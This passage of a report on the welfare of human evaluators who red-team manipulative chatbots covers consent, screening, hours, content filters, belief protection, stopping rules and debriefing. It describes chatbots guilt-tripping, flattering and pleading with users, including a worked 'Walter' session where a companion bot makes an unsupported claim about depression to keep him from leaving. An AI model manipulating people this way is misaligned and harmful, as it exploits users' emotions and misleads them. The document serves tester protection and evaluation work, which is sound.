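Some people find out what this work is like only by doing it. One participant in Zhang and colleagues' study had expected "a really easy job". Another, whose team was hiring, called the advertisement "absurdly vague". Zhang and colleagues recommend describing the types of content in the job advertisement and showing new recruits AI-generated examples of each type.

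Employers should warn applicants for manipulation testing that the model may flatter them, shame them or try to keep them engaged, and that knowing this will protect them only in part. This is the main hazard, and a list of content types leaves it out. Applicants should also be told whether they will write attacks, receive manipulation or read transcripts, and who will be able to read what they type. Employers should add that nobody has followed evaluators for long enough to know the lasting effects.

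Pendse and colleagues draw on a guide for journalists that advises people about to view traumatic material to ask someone who has already seen it exactly what it is like. An applicant could have that conversation with a current evaluator, without a manager present.

Kim and colleagues asked for consent more than once. Their advertisement mentioned offensive content about applicants' education, and applicants agreed to that risk before enrolling. On the day of the session, the researchers went through the form aloud and continued only with those who confirmed. Distress still rose sharply during the session. People can knowingly accept a risk and still be harmed, so exposure needs to be limited even when they consent. People also can't predict how a month with a manipulative chatbot will affect them, so it makes sense to ask for consent again after the first week and whenever the brief or the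 model changes.

### Refusing a topic or stopping early

The right to stop gives people little protection if they lose money by using it. Participants in the Korean study lost nothing by stopping, and one did stop early. A contractor paid per completed conversation would have lost income by doing the same. Paying for booked time removes that penalty, as long as managers don't bring it back through output targets. One participant in Zhang and colleagues' study was reluctant to attend even a career event, because the time would come out of the hours on which the employer judged productivity.

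When someone refuses a topic, the work may pass to whoever finds it hardest to say no. At the Chinese company described earlier, testing for pornography moved to women after men objected. A manager can guard against this by recording who handles which topics, and by leaving enough slack in the schedule to hand a refused scenario to a simulated user or drop it.

The people best able to recognise a harm from experience may also be hurt most by testing for it. One red-teamer told Zhang and colleagues that a testing team should not consist only of white men, but also that repeatedly seeing offensive material about oneself could have a long-term effect. Similarly, a bereaved evaluator may notice things in the widower scenario that others miss, but it may also distress her more, which is a reason to offer her the scenario rather than assign it.

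### Should applicants take a psychological test?

The argument for screening is that an employer should not knowingly expose someone with severe trauma symptoms to a model that may make those symptoms worse. Kim and colleagues excluded seven applicants for this reason and gave them information about counselling.

Their study cannot show whether the screening worked, because none of those seven did the task. The screening did miss people, since the researchers recommended follow-up support for five of the 20 who passed. None of the studies of red-teamers described earlier followed participants for months, so they cannot show whether a questionnaire predicts lasting illness either.

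Screening with even a fairly good test would turn away many people who would have been fine. Suppose that 20 of 200 applicants would become ill in the job, and that a questionnaire flags 70% of them and clears 80% of the rest. It would flag 50 people, 36 of whom would not have become ill.

| | Would become ill | Would stay well | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 14 | 36 | 50 |
| Cleared | 6 | 144 | 150 |

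In this invented example, only 14 of the 50 applicants flagged by the test (28%) would have become ill, and six of those it cleared would become ill anyway. No one has measured the real figures for evaluators, but when most applicants would cope, false alarms are likely to outnumber correct ones unless the test is very accurate.

Job applicants may also hide their symptoms, and they have more reason to do so than Kim's applicants did, because they risk losing a salary rather than a $38 payment. If reporting symptoms counts against applicants, the test may admit the people who conceal the most, and they may learn not to mention symptoms later.

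Disability law limits what employers can ask about health, because long-lasting depression or PTSD can count as a disability. In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 generally bars health questions before a job offer, except for purposes such as establishing whether the applicant can do something intrinsic to the work. In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act bars disability-related questions before a conditional offer. After the offer, an employer may require a medical examination if everyone entering the same type of job has one, but it can reject a disabled person because of the results only for reasons that are related to the job and consistent with business necessity. EU law forbids disability discrimination at work, but the detailed rules on health questions vary between member states.

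A less intrusive option is to give everyone a list of topics after hiring and let them cross out any they don't want, without giving a reason. An evaluator whose father has just died can then avoid bereavement scenarios without telling anyone about the death. The Korean study offers a little support for asking about specific topics. Participants who were more satisfied with their university had smaller rises in distress when the model insulted it (a correlation of −0.45), although with 20 people this could easily be due to chance. On present evidence, such a list is easier to defend than a test that decides who gets the job.

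### Cover for contractors

An evaluator's contract often determines what help she can afford. Pendse and colleagues mention a contract content moderator who had no suitable insurance and had to ask full-time colleagues for money to see her psychiatrist. This problem is worst in the United States, where health insurance often comes through an employer. Contractors in Europe can usually use public health services, but they may wait a long time and may not get sick pay.

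Pendse and colleagues suggest as a model the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA, whose members often move between short jobs. When they wrote, members could qualify for health insurance by earning roughly $27,540 or working more than 106 days, consecutive or not. A similar body for red-teamers could add up their work across several companies, but it would take years to build and would not help someone who tests for two weeks a year.

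A company can act sooner by paying directly for a contractor's counselling, both during the contract and for some time after it ends. Kim and colleagues offered free counselling for a week after a single session. That may be enough for a 45-minute task, but PTSD can't be diagnosed until symptoms have lasted more than a month, so after a longer project a week of counselling could end before anyone can tell how serious the problem is. If an outside vendor employs the evaluators, the company can require the same counselling in the vendor's contract and ask the evaluators whether they receive it.

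### What laboratories say they provide

Ahmad and colleagues set out OpenAI's position in general terms. They acknowledge that thinking like an adversary and handling harmful content can injure testers psychologically, especially those from marginalised groups. They call mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent "crucial", but do not report what OpenAI's testers received.

Bullwinkel and colleagues, of Microsoft's red team, similarly write that red teams need processes that let testers disengage when they need to and resources to support their mental health. They say their own team draws on well-being research, but they give no figures for how often testers disengage or seek help.

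In the report published with its model Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic commits to working only with data-work platforms that follow its "crowd worker wellness standards". The passage, reproduced by ConductAtlas, a website that catalogues clauses from companies' documents, covers people who do adversarial testing. It does not disclose the standards themselves, which are in procurement contracts.

There is less evidence of what organisations actually do, and it is less consistent. The best-documented case is Anthropic's 2022 project, with the pay and the freedom to skip conversations described earlier. Zhang and colleagues found that support was widely available but not always open to vendors' staff, while most companies in the Chinese interviews offered no formal support. One team in those interviews, which was testing a therapy chatbot, arranged for a counsellor to meet users who showed signs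 of distress during tests, so it could have done the same for its testers.

To judge whether a promise has any practical effect, an outsider could ask how many evaluators it covered, including contractors, and how many topic-change requests managers granted.

### What the law requires of employers

Britain's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect their employees' health as far as is reasonably practicable, and the regulator treats mental health as part of that duty. Regulations from 1999 require employers to assess the risks. The Act also protects others put at risk by the business, who can include contractors.

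Winning compensation is harder because the Court of Appeal held in *Hatton v Sutherland* (2002) that an employer can usually assume an employee will withstand the normal pressures of the job, unless it knows of a particular problem or vulnerability. A company that has warned evaluators of psychological harm may find it difficult to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. But withholding the warning would leave the company in an even weaker position, because it would have ignored a known risk.

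The EU's framework directive of 1989 requires employers to ensure workers' health "in every aspect related to the work". Under its ranking of measures, employers should avoid risks where they can, assess those that remain and tackle them at source, and put collective protection ahead of individual protection. For a red team, that order favours replacing unnecessary human sessions and limiting hours over leaving each evaluator to find a therapist. Member states apply the directive through their own laws, and some, including Belgium, have specific rules on psychological risks. A separate directive gives temporary agency workers the same level of protection as the staff they work beside, but people who are genuinely self-employed fall outside the framework.

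American federal law is weaker on this point. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to remove recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or "serious physical harm", a phrase that does not fit guilt or intrusive memories well. No federal standard covers distressing content. Some state workers' compensation schemes pay little or nothing for a mental injury that has no physical cause. The Act and these schemes usually exclude independent contractors. That may help explain why moderators have turned to lawsuits. The Americans with Disabilities Act protects some employees by requiring employers with at least 15 staff to make reasonable accommodations for a disability, which might include a change of topic.

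### How many hours

No study of red-teamers establishes a safe limit on exposure. The Korean experiment tested a single session, and none of the surveys of content workers compared people assigned to different hours. Finding a limit would require assigning people to different hours and following them for months.

Pendse and colleagues report that conflict photographers compare traumatic material to radiation, whose harm depends on the dose. The comparison is a fair argument for keeping exposure low. But hospital staff who work with radiation wear badges that measure their dose, and the law limits it, while a manager of evaluators has no comparable device for measuring exposure and no numerical limit to apply.

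She still has to schedule the 600 conversations, which total 200 hours. The table compares 15 hours a week, the median for red-teamers in Zhang and colleagues' survey, with a six-hour cap chosen only for illustration. In the last row, software plays the user and grades the results, leaving people with 120 conversations of 20 minutes each.

| Conversations for people | Weekly hours per person | Time for a team of five | Total hours per person |
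|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 15 | Under three weeks | 40 |
| 600 | 6 | Nearly seven weeks | 40 |
| 120 | 6 | About a week and a half | 8 |

Neither figure measures safety. The 15-hour figure describes what nine people happened to be doing in 2023 and does not show that they were well. Six hours could be too many for one evaluator and needlessly few for another.

A cap gives people more time to recover between sessions, but each of them still accumulates 40 hours, as the last column shows. Only automation or a larger team reduces that total. With a companion chatbot, a longer schedule may also add a risk, because attachment grew over the weeks in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. Someone who spends seven weeks on the same model could switch personas or alternate with another product.

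Deadlines will make any cap on hours harder to keep. The EU's code of practice treats 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations. If a company allows only that minimum, five people working six hours a week will complete 120 of the 200 hours. To finish, the company would need to use nine people or cut the number of conversations. Adding people lowers each person's hours but exposes more people. This is worthwhile if harm builds up with repetition, but not if the first few sessions cause most of it. Existing studies don't show which is true.

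The schedule also leaves out labelling. If an evaluator spends another 20 minutes rereading and marking each conversation, the 200 hours become 400, and at six hours a week the work takes more than 13 weeks. Rereading a guilt-trip is still exposure, so it should count towards the cap.

Hours are a crude measure because an hour of mild flattery counts the same as an hour of cruelty. Participants in Zhang and colleagues' study preferred measures of their work that took account of severity as well as time and quantity. A manager could count time spent on the harshest scenarios double. Under a cap of six hours a week, an evaluator who received only the conversations flagged by the grader would then stop after three hours, or nine conversations.

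## Reducing harm during a session

Capping hours limits how much manipulative material evaluators see, but it doesn't make the remaining hours any easier. Managers can also change what evaluators see on screen, how they deal with the model's claims and what they type. Researchers have tested some of these measures, with mixed results, while others are supported only by reasoning.

### Blurred and colourless images

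The most studied measure is to blur disturbing images or remove their colour. Facebook offers its moderators both options. Either could plausibly help, because colour adds to emotional arousal and blurring hides wounds and faces.

*Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments testing this approach. For the first, the researchers recruited 309 people online, few of whom had moderated content before, and taught them Facebook's rules. Participants then judged 32 images, 24 of them disturbing. Each person was randomly assigned to see all the images blurred, all in greyscale or all unmodified. Participants rated their mood and anxiety before and after the task. They then read science articles for five minutes and pressed a key whenever one of the images came to mind involuntarily.

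Mood worsened and anxiety rose by about the same amount in all three groups. By the researchers' analysis, these results were roughly 20 times as likely if the filters had no effect as if they had one. The filters didn't reduce intrusions either. The blurred group reported about 40% more of them than the unmodified group, although that gap could be due to chance. People who saw blurred images also said they had put a lot of effort into imagining the missing details, so blurring may lead viewers to imagine the horror for themselves.

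In the second experiment, 365 other people chose their own format. Most (255) chose unmodified images, usually because they wanted to judge them accurately, while 59 chose greyscale and 51 chose blur. Those who chose a filter did no better on mood, anxiety or the number of intrusions, and they found their intrusions more distressing. This comparison is weaker than the first because it lacked random assignment. If squeamish people were more likely to choose a filter, their sensitivity could have hidden a real benefit. But about two-thirds of those who chose greyscale said that it had lessened the impact of the images, so an employer who relied on their opinions would have concluded that the filter worked.

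Two earlier studies were more encouraging. *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers* (Karunakaran and Ramakrishan, 2019) studied moderators working on live review queues at Google. According to Lewitzka and colleagues, the moderators spent two weeks with ordinary images and then two weeks with either greyscale images (76 people) or blurred ones (37). Positive feelings rose with greyscale and fell with blur, which the moderators found frustrating. Neither filter changed negative feelings.

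In *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, Das, Dang and Lease (2020) had online workers judge nine images each, using one of six displays. Workers who could adjust the blur with a slider reported more positive feelings than those who saw unblurred images, but negative feelings did not differ between displays. Of the workers who could uncover part of an image by moving the mouse over it, 18% expected the job to leave them emotionally drained, compared with 40% of those who saw unblurred images. A strong blur that workers could not adjust lowered their accuracy by about 27 percentage points, while the adjustable versions had little effect on accuracy.

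Participants' expectations could explain why these studies found benefits and Lewitzka's did not. Someone who expects a filter to help may report a better mood even if it has no effect. The Google moderators had seen unfiltered images for two weeks before getting the filter, so they knew what had changed and could guess why. The people in Lewitzka's first experiment saw only one format and had no particular reason to expect relief.

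A weakness of this explanation is that people who chose a filter in the second experiment expected it to help, yet their mood scores were no better. Lewitzka and colleagues suggest that choosing once at the start gives people less feeling of control than adjusting each image, as Das's workers could. To separate the effects of control and expectation, researchers could give every participant a slider but tell only half that it is meant to protect their mood.

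Tests so far have found no benefit from a fixed blur or greyscale filter. An adjustable blur has some support, but the evidence comes from a single short task and rests partly on people's guesses about how a whole day of it would feel. It is still worth offering to evaluators who grade images, because it is easy to provide and they can turn it off. For video, *Exploring intervention techniques to alleviate negative emotions* reports that a cartoon-style filter, or pleasant clips placed between the disturbing ones, reduced moderators' negative emotions.

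### When the material is text

Most chatbot evaluators work with text, which can't be turned grey like an image. The closest equivalent to blurring is software that softens the wording. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *HateBuffer*, had 80 people in South Korea judge 100 news comments, half of them hateful. Twenty participants saw the original comments. For the others, the software hid which group was under attack, replaced the harshest phrases with milder ones, or did both and let the reader click to see the original.

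Mood fell and fatigue rose in all four groups, with no significant difference between them. Yet participants rated the altered comments as less hateful, and 75% agreed that the milder phrases had protected them. Blurred images had also made people feel protected without a measurable benefit. With only 20 people in each group, a modest benefit could have gone undetected. People who read the milder phrases also spent 26 minutes on the task instead of 18, which may have offset some of the relief. Softened wording has therefore been tested without showing a benefit, though this finding is less certain than the one for image filters.

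It also works badly for manipulation testing, because the exact wording is the evidence. If the companion chatbot said that it would spend the night wondering what it did wrong, and the software changed this to "the model expressed regret", the grader would have no guilt-trip to label. A softened version might help someone sort transcripts by topic, but whoever labels them has to read the original.

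Evaluators can read a summary before the transcript, which leaves the transcript itself unaltered. Park and colleagues cite research in which people received a summary of hostile replies to their posts before deciding whether to read them. Those who read on said the replies affected them less because they knew what was coming. An evaluator could begin with a line such as "the model insults the user's weight from message 40 onwards". Self-reports give this measure some support, but the HateBuffer results are a reason for caution about relying on them. A grader who read such a summary would also know what to look for, so the people whose labels the team counts should see only the topic and severity, not the tactic.

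*Awe versus aww* tested whether showing content moderators pictures of baby animals or grand landscapes during breaks would reduce the build-up of negative emotion. More than 300 experienced moderators read and judged 200 invented social media posts. The pictures had little effect on the build-up, which was stronger in people who had done the job for longer. Breaks may still be worthwhile without the pictures.

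Three other changes could plausibly help, but none of these studies tested them on evaluators. The first is to have evaluators read a log instead of chatting with the model live. The model cannot adapt to someone who is only reading, and the evaluator can skip ahead or stop without the model pleading with them to stay. However, a person or a program has to hold the conversation first, and simulated users are often too agreeable to provoke the behaviour being tested.

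Turning off a model's voice might make it seem less like a person, and typing gives the evaluator time to think between replies. If customers will use the product by voice, the team has to run some sessions that way, but it can explore in text and use voice only to confirm what it finds.

Splitting a long conversation gives the evaluator time to recover and to check the model's claims. But splitting a two-hour conversation into daily sessions would reproduce the routine in which attachment grew in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. It may be safer to take a long break on the same day, or to save the conversation and let a colleague continue it.

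### Protecting against changed beliefs

People tend to judge a statement as truer if they have met it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. A common explanation is that a repeated statement is easier to process, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*. After correcting for signs that small studies with weak results had gone unpublished, they estimated an average effect of 0.37 standard deviations, which is fairly small.

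The effect was about the same for true and false statements, for exact and rephrased repeats, and for speech and writing. The model's varied wording therefore does little to protect an evaluator who runs one scenario thirty times, and turning off the voice would not help with this problem.

Content moderators see the same false claims repeatedly, and some former moderators have told journalists that the posts they reviewed led them to doubt aspects of the Holocaust. Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, tested whether repetition makes false claims more believable to people who evaluate content for a living. They worked with TaskUs, which supplies moderators to technology firms and employed several of the researchers.

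In the first experiment, 199 moderators, mostly in India and the Philippines, rated how interesting they found 16 headlines about COVID-19, half of them false. After some questionnaires, they rated the accuracy of 48 headlines, including the original 16. They judged 45.3% of the new headlines and 48.5% of the repeated ones to be true. Lin and colleagues correctly describe this as a 7.1% relative increase, but it amounts to about three more headlines in every hundred. The difference was similar for true and false headlines.

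In a second experiment, the researchers tested a remedy on 239 other moderators. They randomly assigned some to rate each headline's accuracy when they first saw it, and the others to rate how interesting it was. Among those who rated interest, repetition raised the perceived accuracy of false headlines by 0.09 points on a six-point scale. Rating accuracy at first sight lowered that effect by 0.15 points (95% interval 0.02 to 0.28), enough to cancel it. Larger experiments with 997 members of the public in India and 1,184 in the Philippines gave much the same result.

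The wider literature supports this. In the studies that Ye and colleagues pooled, the illusory-truth effect averaged 0.42 standard deviations when people first did an unrelated task with the statements, and 0.10 when they first judged whether the statements were true. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, found that focusing on accuracy also removed the effect when people saw a lot of advertising. This setting is a little closer to a manipulative chatbot, because advertisements are meant to persuade. Judging accuracy at first sight is therefore the best-supported measure in this area, and can be graded as tested and helpful against repeated factual claims.

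The protection seems to fade after about two days, according to Ye and colleagues, and Lin's moderators gave their final ratings in the same sitting. But an evaluator may work with the same model for weeks.

Whether judging a claim's accuracy protects people also depends on what they already know. The British Psychological Society describes experiments in which judging accuracy protected people from false statements they knew enough to reject, such as one naming the wrong planet as closest to the sun. It did not later protect them from obscure false statements, such as the claim that Garfield was the twenty-first US president. A statistic that a model invents about a little-known supplement is similarly obscure, so judging its accuracy may not protect a red-teamer.

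Much personalised manipulation contains no claim that anyone could check. "You were braver than this last week" is partly flattery and partly reproach, so accuracy is the wrong test for it. Even a personal remark that could be false, such as "your family takes you for granted", is harder to dismiss than a headline, because the model built it from what the user typed. Applying Lin's result to remarks like these would be a guess.

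Warning evaluators about the model's motives may cover some of this gap. Such a warning roughly halved persuasion in the experiments by Orchinik and Rand. In one of the two experiments, the chatbot argued about housing policy using either facts or emotional appeals, so the test covered more than factual arguments. Ye and colleagues found that a general warning that some statements might be false made no clear difference to the illusory truth effect. These findings are compatible because a person can resist an argument and still find its contents familiar a week later. An evaluator therefore has reason both to read a reminder before the session of what the model may try and to judge each factual claim as it arrives.

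She can do the second with a simple log. Each time the model makes a new factual claim that bears on the test, she marks it true, false or "don't know". After the session, somebody checks the "don't know" claims and tells her whether they are true. This feedback is probably worth the effort. In the studies where participants later learned that a statement was false, repetition made it seem less true than a new statement, although only seven results support that finding. Merely labelling statements as false had no reliable effect.

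Software could also flag manipulative tactics during the conversation, as the interfaces in *AI Watchdog* (2026) are meant to do. But a red-team evaluator who sees the flags before forming her own judgment no longer provides an independent label, so the team could show the flags to a colleague instead.

### Working rules and the reasons for them

The following rules are precautions based on what is known about how distress and influence arise. None of the experiments above tested them, and their effectiveness is unknown.

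Prepared prompts spread the responsibility for what the evaluator types. One person interviewed by Zhang and colleagues liked them for that reason. If two colleagues write and approve an abusive opening, the person who sends it has less reason to feel that the cruelty was hers. Prepared prompts also make repeat sessions easier to compare. But a script can't cover everything the model might do, and a team that never departed from its scripts would miss new tactics. It makes sense to script the opening, the lines that are most unpleasant to write and the way out of the conversation, and to improvise the rest.

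The evaluator should use an account and a device that belong to the team. Companion chatbots may remember what users tell them and message users who are away. If she used a personal account, the chatbot could message her that evening about the widower's grief. It could also bring facts from her own life into the next test, which would upset her and spoil the results.

Each persona needs a detailed invented biography. The viewers of blurred images filled in what they could not see, and an evaluator playing a persona with little detail will probably fill the gaps from her own memories. A page of facts may be enough. For a widower, it could cover where he lived, how his wife died, what they argued about and which songs he can no longer listen to. Ideally a colleague writes the biography, because an evaluator who invents a bereavement may draw on a real one without noticing.

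An invented life also makes it easier for evaluators to keep judging whether the model's claims are accurate. When the model tells an evaluator who has no daughter that her daughter neglects her, she knows the claim is false.

A related rule is that evaluators type nothing true about themselves. The drawback is that evaluators may do better work when they draw on their own experience, as Pendse and colleagues argue. An evaluator who has lost a parent can still use that experience to judge which replies would hurt a grieving person, and can record those judgements in her notes, where the model cannot use them.

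For the harshest or longest scenarios, two people can work together, with one typing and the other observing. The model addresses only the typist, so the observer is better placed to notice if the typist starts to defend it. The observer can also look up claims and stop the session. The main objection is that working in pairs doubles the team's total exposure. The 200 hours of conversation in the earlier example would mean 400 hours of exposure, so pairs are best kept for the sessions most likely to go wrong.

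Pairs still need the independent second grader described earlier, who has never talked to the model, because the model may have charmed both people in a session. Pendse and colleagues also report that moderators become emotionally desensitised over time. This may protect them, but a grader who has read many guilt-trips could miss the next one, so the second grader should not always be the team's most experienced reader. Checking one conversation in five would limit the extra exposure and still reveal a large gap between the two sets of labels.

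### A stopping rule in use

A team should write its stopping rule before the session, because an evaluator is badly placed to make the decision during it. Her task is to see how far the model will go, which is always a reason to send one more message, and the model may be giving her others. The rule should rely on events that a colleague could observe, and not only on how she feels. For the companion chatbot, it might tell the pair to end the conversation as soon as one of these things happens:

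1. Forty-five minutes have passed.
2. The model has used the tactic named in the brief three times.
3. The evaluator has typed something true about her own life.
4. The evaluator has begun to argue with the model, or comfort it, as herself.
5. Either person asks to stop, for any reason or none.

The second condition exists because a fourth guilt-trip in the same conversation exposes the tester to more manipulation but adds little information. Testers would learn more about how often the model guilt-trips from a fresh run.

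Stopped conversations must stay in the results, or the team will understate how often the model manipulates. Suppose a team holds 100 conversations and stops 20 of them early, all because the model was manipulative. If 20 of the other 80 also contain manipulation, the true rate is 40%. If the team discarded the stopped conversations as incomplete, it would report 20 in 80, or 25%. The most careful evaluators would lower the reported rate the most, because they would stop more of the manipulative conversations.

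Suppose an evaluator plays Walter, a retired bus driver whose wife died in March, while a colleague reads along. The brief is to find out whether the chatbot uses guilt to keep him from leaving. After 14 minutes, it tells Walter that his daughter only rings out of duty. The colleague notes this, but it does not count towards the second condition, because the brief concerns guilt at parting. At 21 minutes, Walter says goodnight and the chatbot replies that it will be alone in the dark. At 26 minutes, he tries again to leave. It asks how he can do this to it, and adds that people who suddenly give up a companion app often fall back into depression. The evaluator marks the claim about depression "don't know".

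At 33 minutes, the chatbot asks what Walter's wife used to cook on Sundays. This isn't in the biography, so the evaluator types the first thing that comes to mind, the fish soup her own father used to make. She feels fine and wants to try a third goodnight because the answer is almost complete. Her colleague points to the third condition. She closes the window without a farewell, since one would only invite another plea.

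The colleague records that the session ended at 33 minutes under the third condition, with two uses of guilt. The session goes into the results as a manipulative conversation. He then looks up the claim about depression and tells her what he found. Before anyone plays Walter again, he adds a Sunday dish to the biography.

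## Debriefing, peer support and treatment after sessions

The evaluator who ended her chat with Walter after 33 minutes may still be thinking about the chatbot's reproaches when she gets home. Employers offer several kinds of help for the hours and months after a session. Most of the evidence on this help comes from soldiers, police officers, accident victims and content moderators, so applying it to red-teamers involves some guesswork.

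### Leaving the role behind

De-roling is a routine that actors use to leave a character behind after a performance. Pendse and colleagues explain why some actors need one. Actors who played patients with depression or advancing cancer for medical trainees began to notice the symptoms in their own daily lives. Others mistook a character's thoughts for their own, or had nightmares about things that had happened only to the character.

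An evaluator could adapt the actors' methods into a routine of about five minutes:

1. She logs out of the persona's profile and closes the app she used for testing.
2. She stands up and goes to another room, or at least moves away from the test machine.
3. She says her own name and a few things that are true of her and not of Walter. She is 31, she has never married, and she is meeting a friend at seven.
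4. She describes Walter in the third person, as a man she knows: "He found it hard to say goodnight."
5. She names anything of her own that she lent him, such as her father's fish soup.

Pendse and colleagues base their case for de-roling on theatre practice and actors' accounts, not on experiments. The fourth step has some indirect support. *No evidence of protection* (McDonough, Lewitzka and colleagues, 2026) cites a pooled analysis of 100 studies in which taking a more distant view of something upsetting reduced the emotion by about half a standard deviation. The paper also describes an experiment in which people who talked to themselves in the third person felt less shame after a public speech.

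An experiment by McDonough and colleagues is a reason not to generalise that finding. Guides for journalists advise anyone handling traumatic images to picture bulletproof glass between themselves and the screen, and Pendse and colleagues pass the idea on to red-teamers. McDonough and colleagues gave 202 people much the same task as in the blurring experiments described earlier, and told about half of them to imagine the glass. Those people averaged 9.4 intrusions during the next five minutes of reading, compared with 9.9 for everyone else. The result was about six times as likely if imagining the glass had no effect as if it had one. Anxiety and mood were no better either. De-roling, like the glass, is a plausible idea from people who know the work well, but that is not enough to show that it helps.

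De-roling is still worth offering, in paid time, because it takes only five minutes. It probably suits some roles better than others. A tester who has played a trafficker has an obvious character to leave behind, and Pendse and colleagues suggest thinking of that character as a separate person whom the tester works alongside. The evaluator who played Walter may be more troubled by what the model said. She can tell herself that it was talking to Walter, but she may find that harder to believe when the remark was about the fish soup.

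### Two kinds of debriefing

"Debriefing" can mean reviewing the work or talking about feelings. *Evaluation of a training programme for critical incident debrief facilitators* draws this distinction for hospitals, where staff hold some debriefs to learn from an event and others to help colleagues after a traumatic one.

An operational review concerns the test, and covers the kind of record-keeping and fact-checking that followed the Walter session.

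Psychological debriefing addresses people's reactions to a traumatic event. Stileman and Jones (2023) trace the best-known version in *Revisiting the debriefing debate* to Jeffrey Mitchell, a psychologist and former firefighter who designed it in the 1980s to prevent PTSD in groups of emergency workers. Within about three days of the event, trained facilitators lead the group through seven phases, usually in a single session of one to three hours. Members talk about what happened and how they reacted, and the facilitators explain that such reactions are normal.

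Similar sessions later spread beyond the workplace to individual victims of accidents, burns and crime. Rose, Bisson and colleagues (2002) reviewed trials of these sessions for the Cochrane Collaboration in *Psychological debriefing for preventing post traumatic stress disorder (PTSD)* and found no reduction in symptoms at any point. Debriefed people had slightly worse PTSD symptoms than others, by 0.11 standard deviations after one to four months, 0.26 after six to thirteen months and 0.17 after three years. Only the difference at six to thirteen months is distinguishable from zero, and only just (95% interval 0.01 to 0.50). Rose and colleagues concluded that compulsory debriefing of trauma victims should cease.

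Stileman and Jones set out a reasonable reply from supporters of debriefing. In the two trials that reported harm, the debriefed patients already had worse injuries, and adjusting for this removed most or all of the difference. Some sessions lasted less than an hour, and some facilitators had little training. The participants were also individual members of the public, not teams of workers who knew each other.

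Stileman and Jones therefore pooled 21 studies of debriefing after traumatic events at work. The estimated benefit depended heavily on the studies' design. Negative numbers mean fewer symptoms.

| Design | Effect on PTSD symptoms | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Same people before and after, no comparison group | −1.78 | −2.93 to −0.64 |
| Comparison group, not randomised | −0.19 | −0.45 to 0.06 |
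| Randomised trial | −0.05 | −0.20 to 0.10 |

Most people feel better some weeks after a bad event, with or without help, which probably explains much of the very large effect in the first row. A laboratory that surveyed its testers the day after a distressing session and again a month later could easily see a similar improvement and credit its debriefing programme.

Without the uncontrolled studies, the overall effect was −0.11 and not statistically significant. Studies of single sessions alone showed a small benefit (−0.19), but this was one of many subgroup comparisons. *Social Support Interventions and Post‐Trauma Psychopathology in High‐Risk Professionals* also cites two randomised trials in which debriefing slightly helped soldiers under high stress. The trial participants who most resemble evaluators were 52 researchers who study violence. In that trial, the debriefed group had more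 symptoms, by 0.62 standard deviations, but with so few people, the true difference could be anything from trivial to very large.

NICE, which issues guidelines for the health service in England, advises against psychological debriefing for preventing or treating PTSD. According to *Analysis and evaluation of peer group support for doctors in postgraduate training*, the World Health Organization also advises against single-session debriefing after trauma. *Effectiveness of psychological interventions for remote workplace trauma* (Brooks, Guruswamy and Greenberg, 2026) reviewed 28 studies of staff who regularly deal with traumatic material or trauma victims, and its clearest recommendation was to avoid mandatory debriefing. In one of those studies, police officers who had attended a debriefing after a plane crash had more symptoms of hyperarousal 18 months later than officers who had not.

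A laboratory that makes debriefing compulsory should check whether it is requiring an operational review or a discussion of feelings. It can require the review, since that is part of the job, and ten minutes will often be enough. Nobody needs to ask evaluators how they felt about what the chatbot said, but those who want to talk about it should be able to do so in working time, with someone they choose.

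None of these trials shows that asking a tester whether she is all right is harmful. Most of them tested a formal session about one frightening event, such as a robbery or a road accident, which differs from a week of guilt-trips from a chatbot. Brooks and colleagues also describe a survey in which investigators of child abuse images who could debrief daily tended to have better mental health. The survey cannot show that access to debriefing caused this, but offering debriefing is easier to defend than requiring it.

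According to Stileman and Jones, other researchers concluded from the failed trials that debriefing should not happen too soon, last less than an hour, be led by untrained facilitators or involve too much probing for detail. A compulsory 15-minute debrief straight after the session, in which a team leader asks the tester to go back over the worst exchange, would go against all four recommendations.

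### Colleagues and counsellors

The link mentioned earlier between talking to colleagues and lower distress comes from the first survey of moderators by Spence and colleagues. *Content moderator coping strategies*, a further analysis of that survey, compared sources of support. About 83% of the moderators talked to colleagues about distressing work, and those who did also had better well-being. Talking to people outside work made no detectable difference. Moderators who felt able to talk to a manager were doing better, but those who had actually talked to one were no less distressed than those who had not.

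Well-being services showed the same odd pattern. Moderators whose employer offered a service were healthier than those whose employer did not, but the roughly two-thirds who used one were no healthier than those who did not use one.

People who feel ill are more likely to seek counselling, so an employer who compares moderators who use it with those who don't might wrongly conclude that it is useless. Suppose that 50 of 100 moderators are distressed and would score 20 on a distress scale without help, while the other 50 would score 8. Counselling lowers a distressed person's score by 4 points and does nothing for anyone else. If 30 of the distressed moderators and 20 of the others use it, users and non-users both average 12.8.

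| | Used the service | Did not use it |
|---|---|---|
| Distressed moderators | 30 people, average 16 | 20 people, average 20 |
| Other moderators | 20 people, average 8 | 30 people, average 8 |
| Everyone | 50 people, average 12.8 | 50 people, average 12.8 |

A survey of these moderators would find no link between using the service and distress, even though the service had helped 30 people. If a few more distressed moderators had sought help, the service would have appeared harmful.

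Selection effects could also exaggerate the apparent benefit of support from colleagues. People who are depressed often withdraw, so talking less to colleagues may be a symptom of depression rather than a cause. Moderators who can talk freely to their colleagues and managers may also work for better employers, which would also explain why having a service seemed to matter more than using it.

When Spence and DeMarco repeated the survey at a single company, service users again had no less general distress, but had less secondary trauma. The evidence for that difference is weak (p = .036, one of nine comparisons). Of the participants, 61% said the service made them feel heard or valued, and 40% thought it had improved their mental health. Those results are worthwhile for an employer, but they do not show that symptoms fell.

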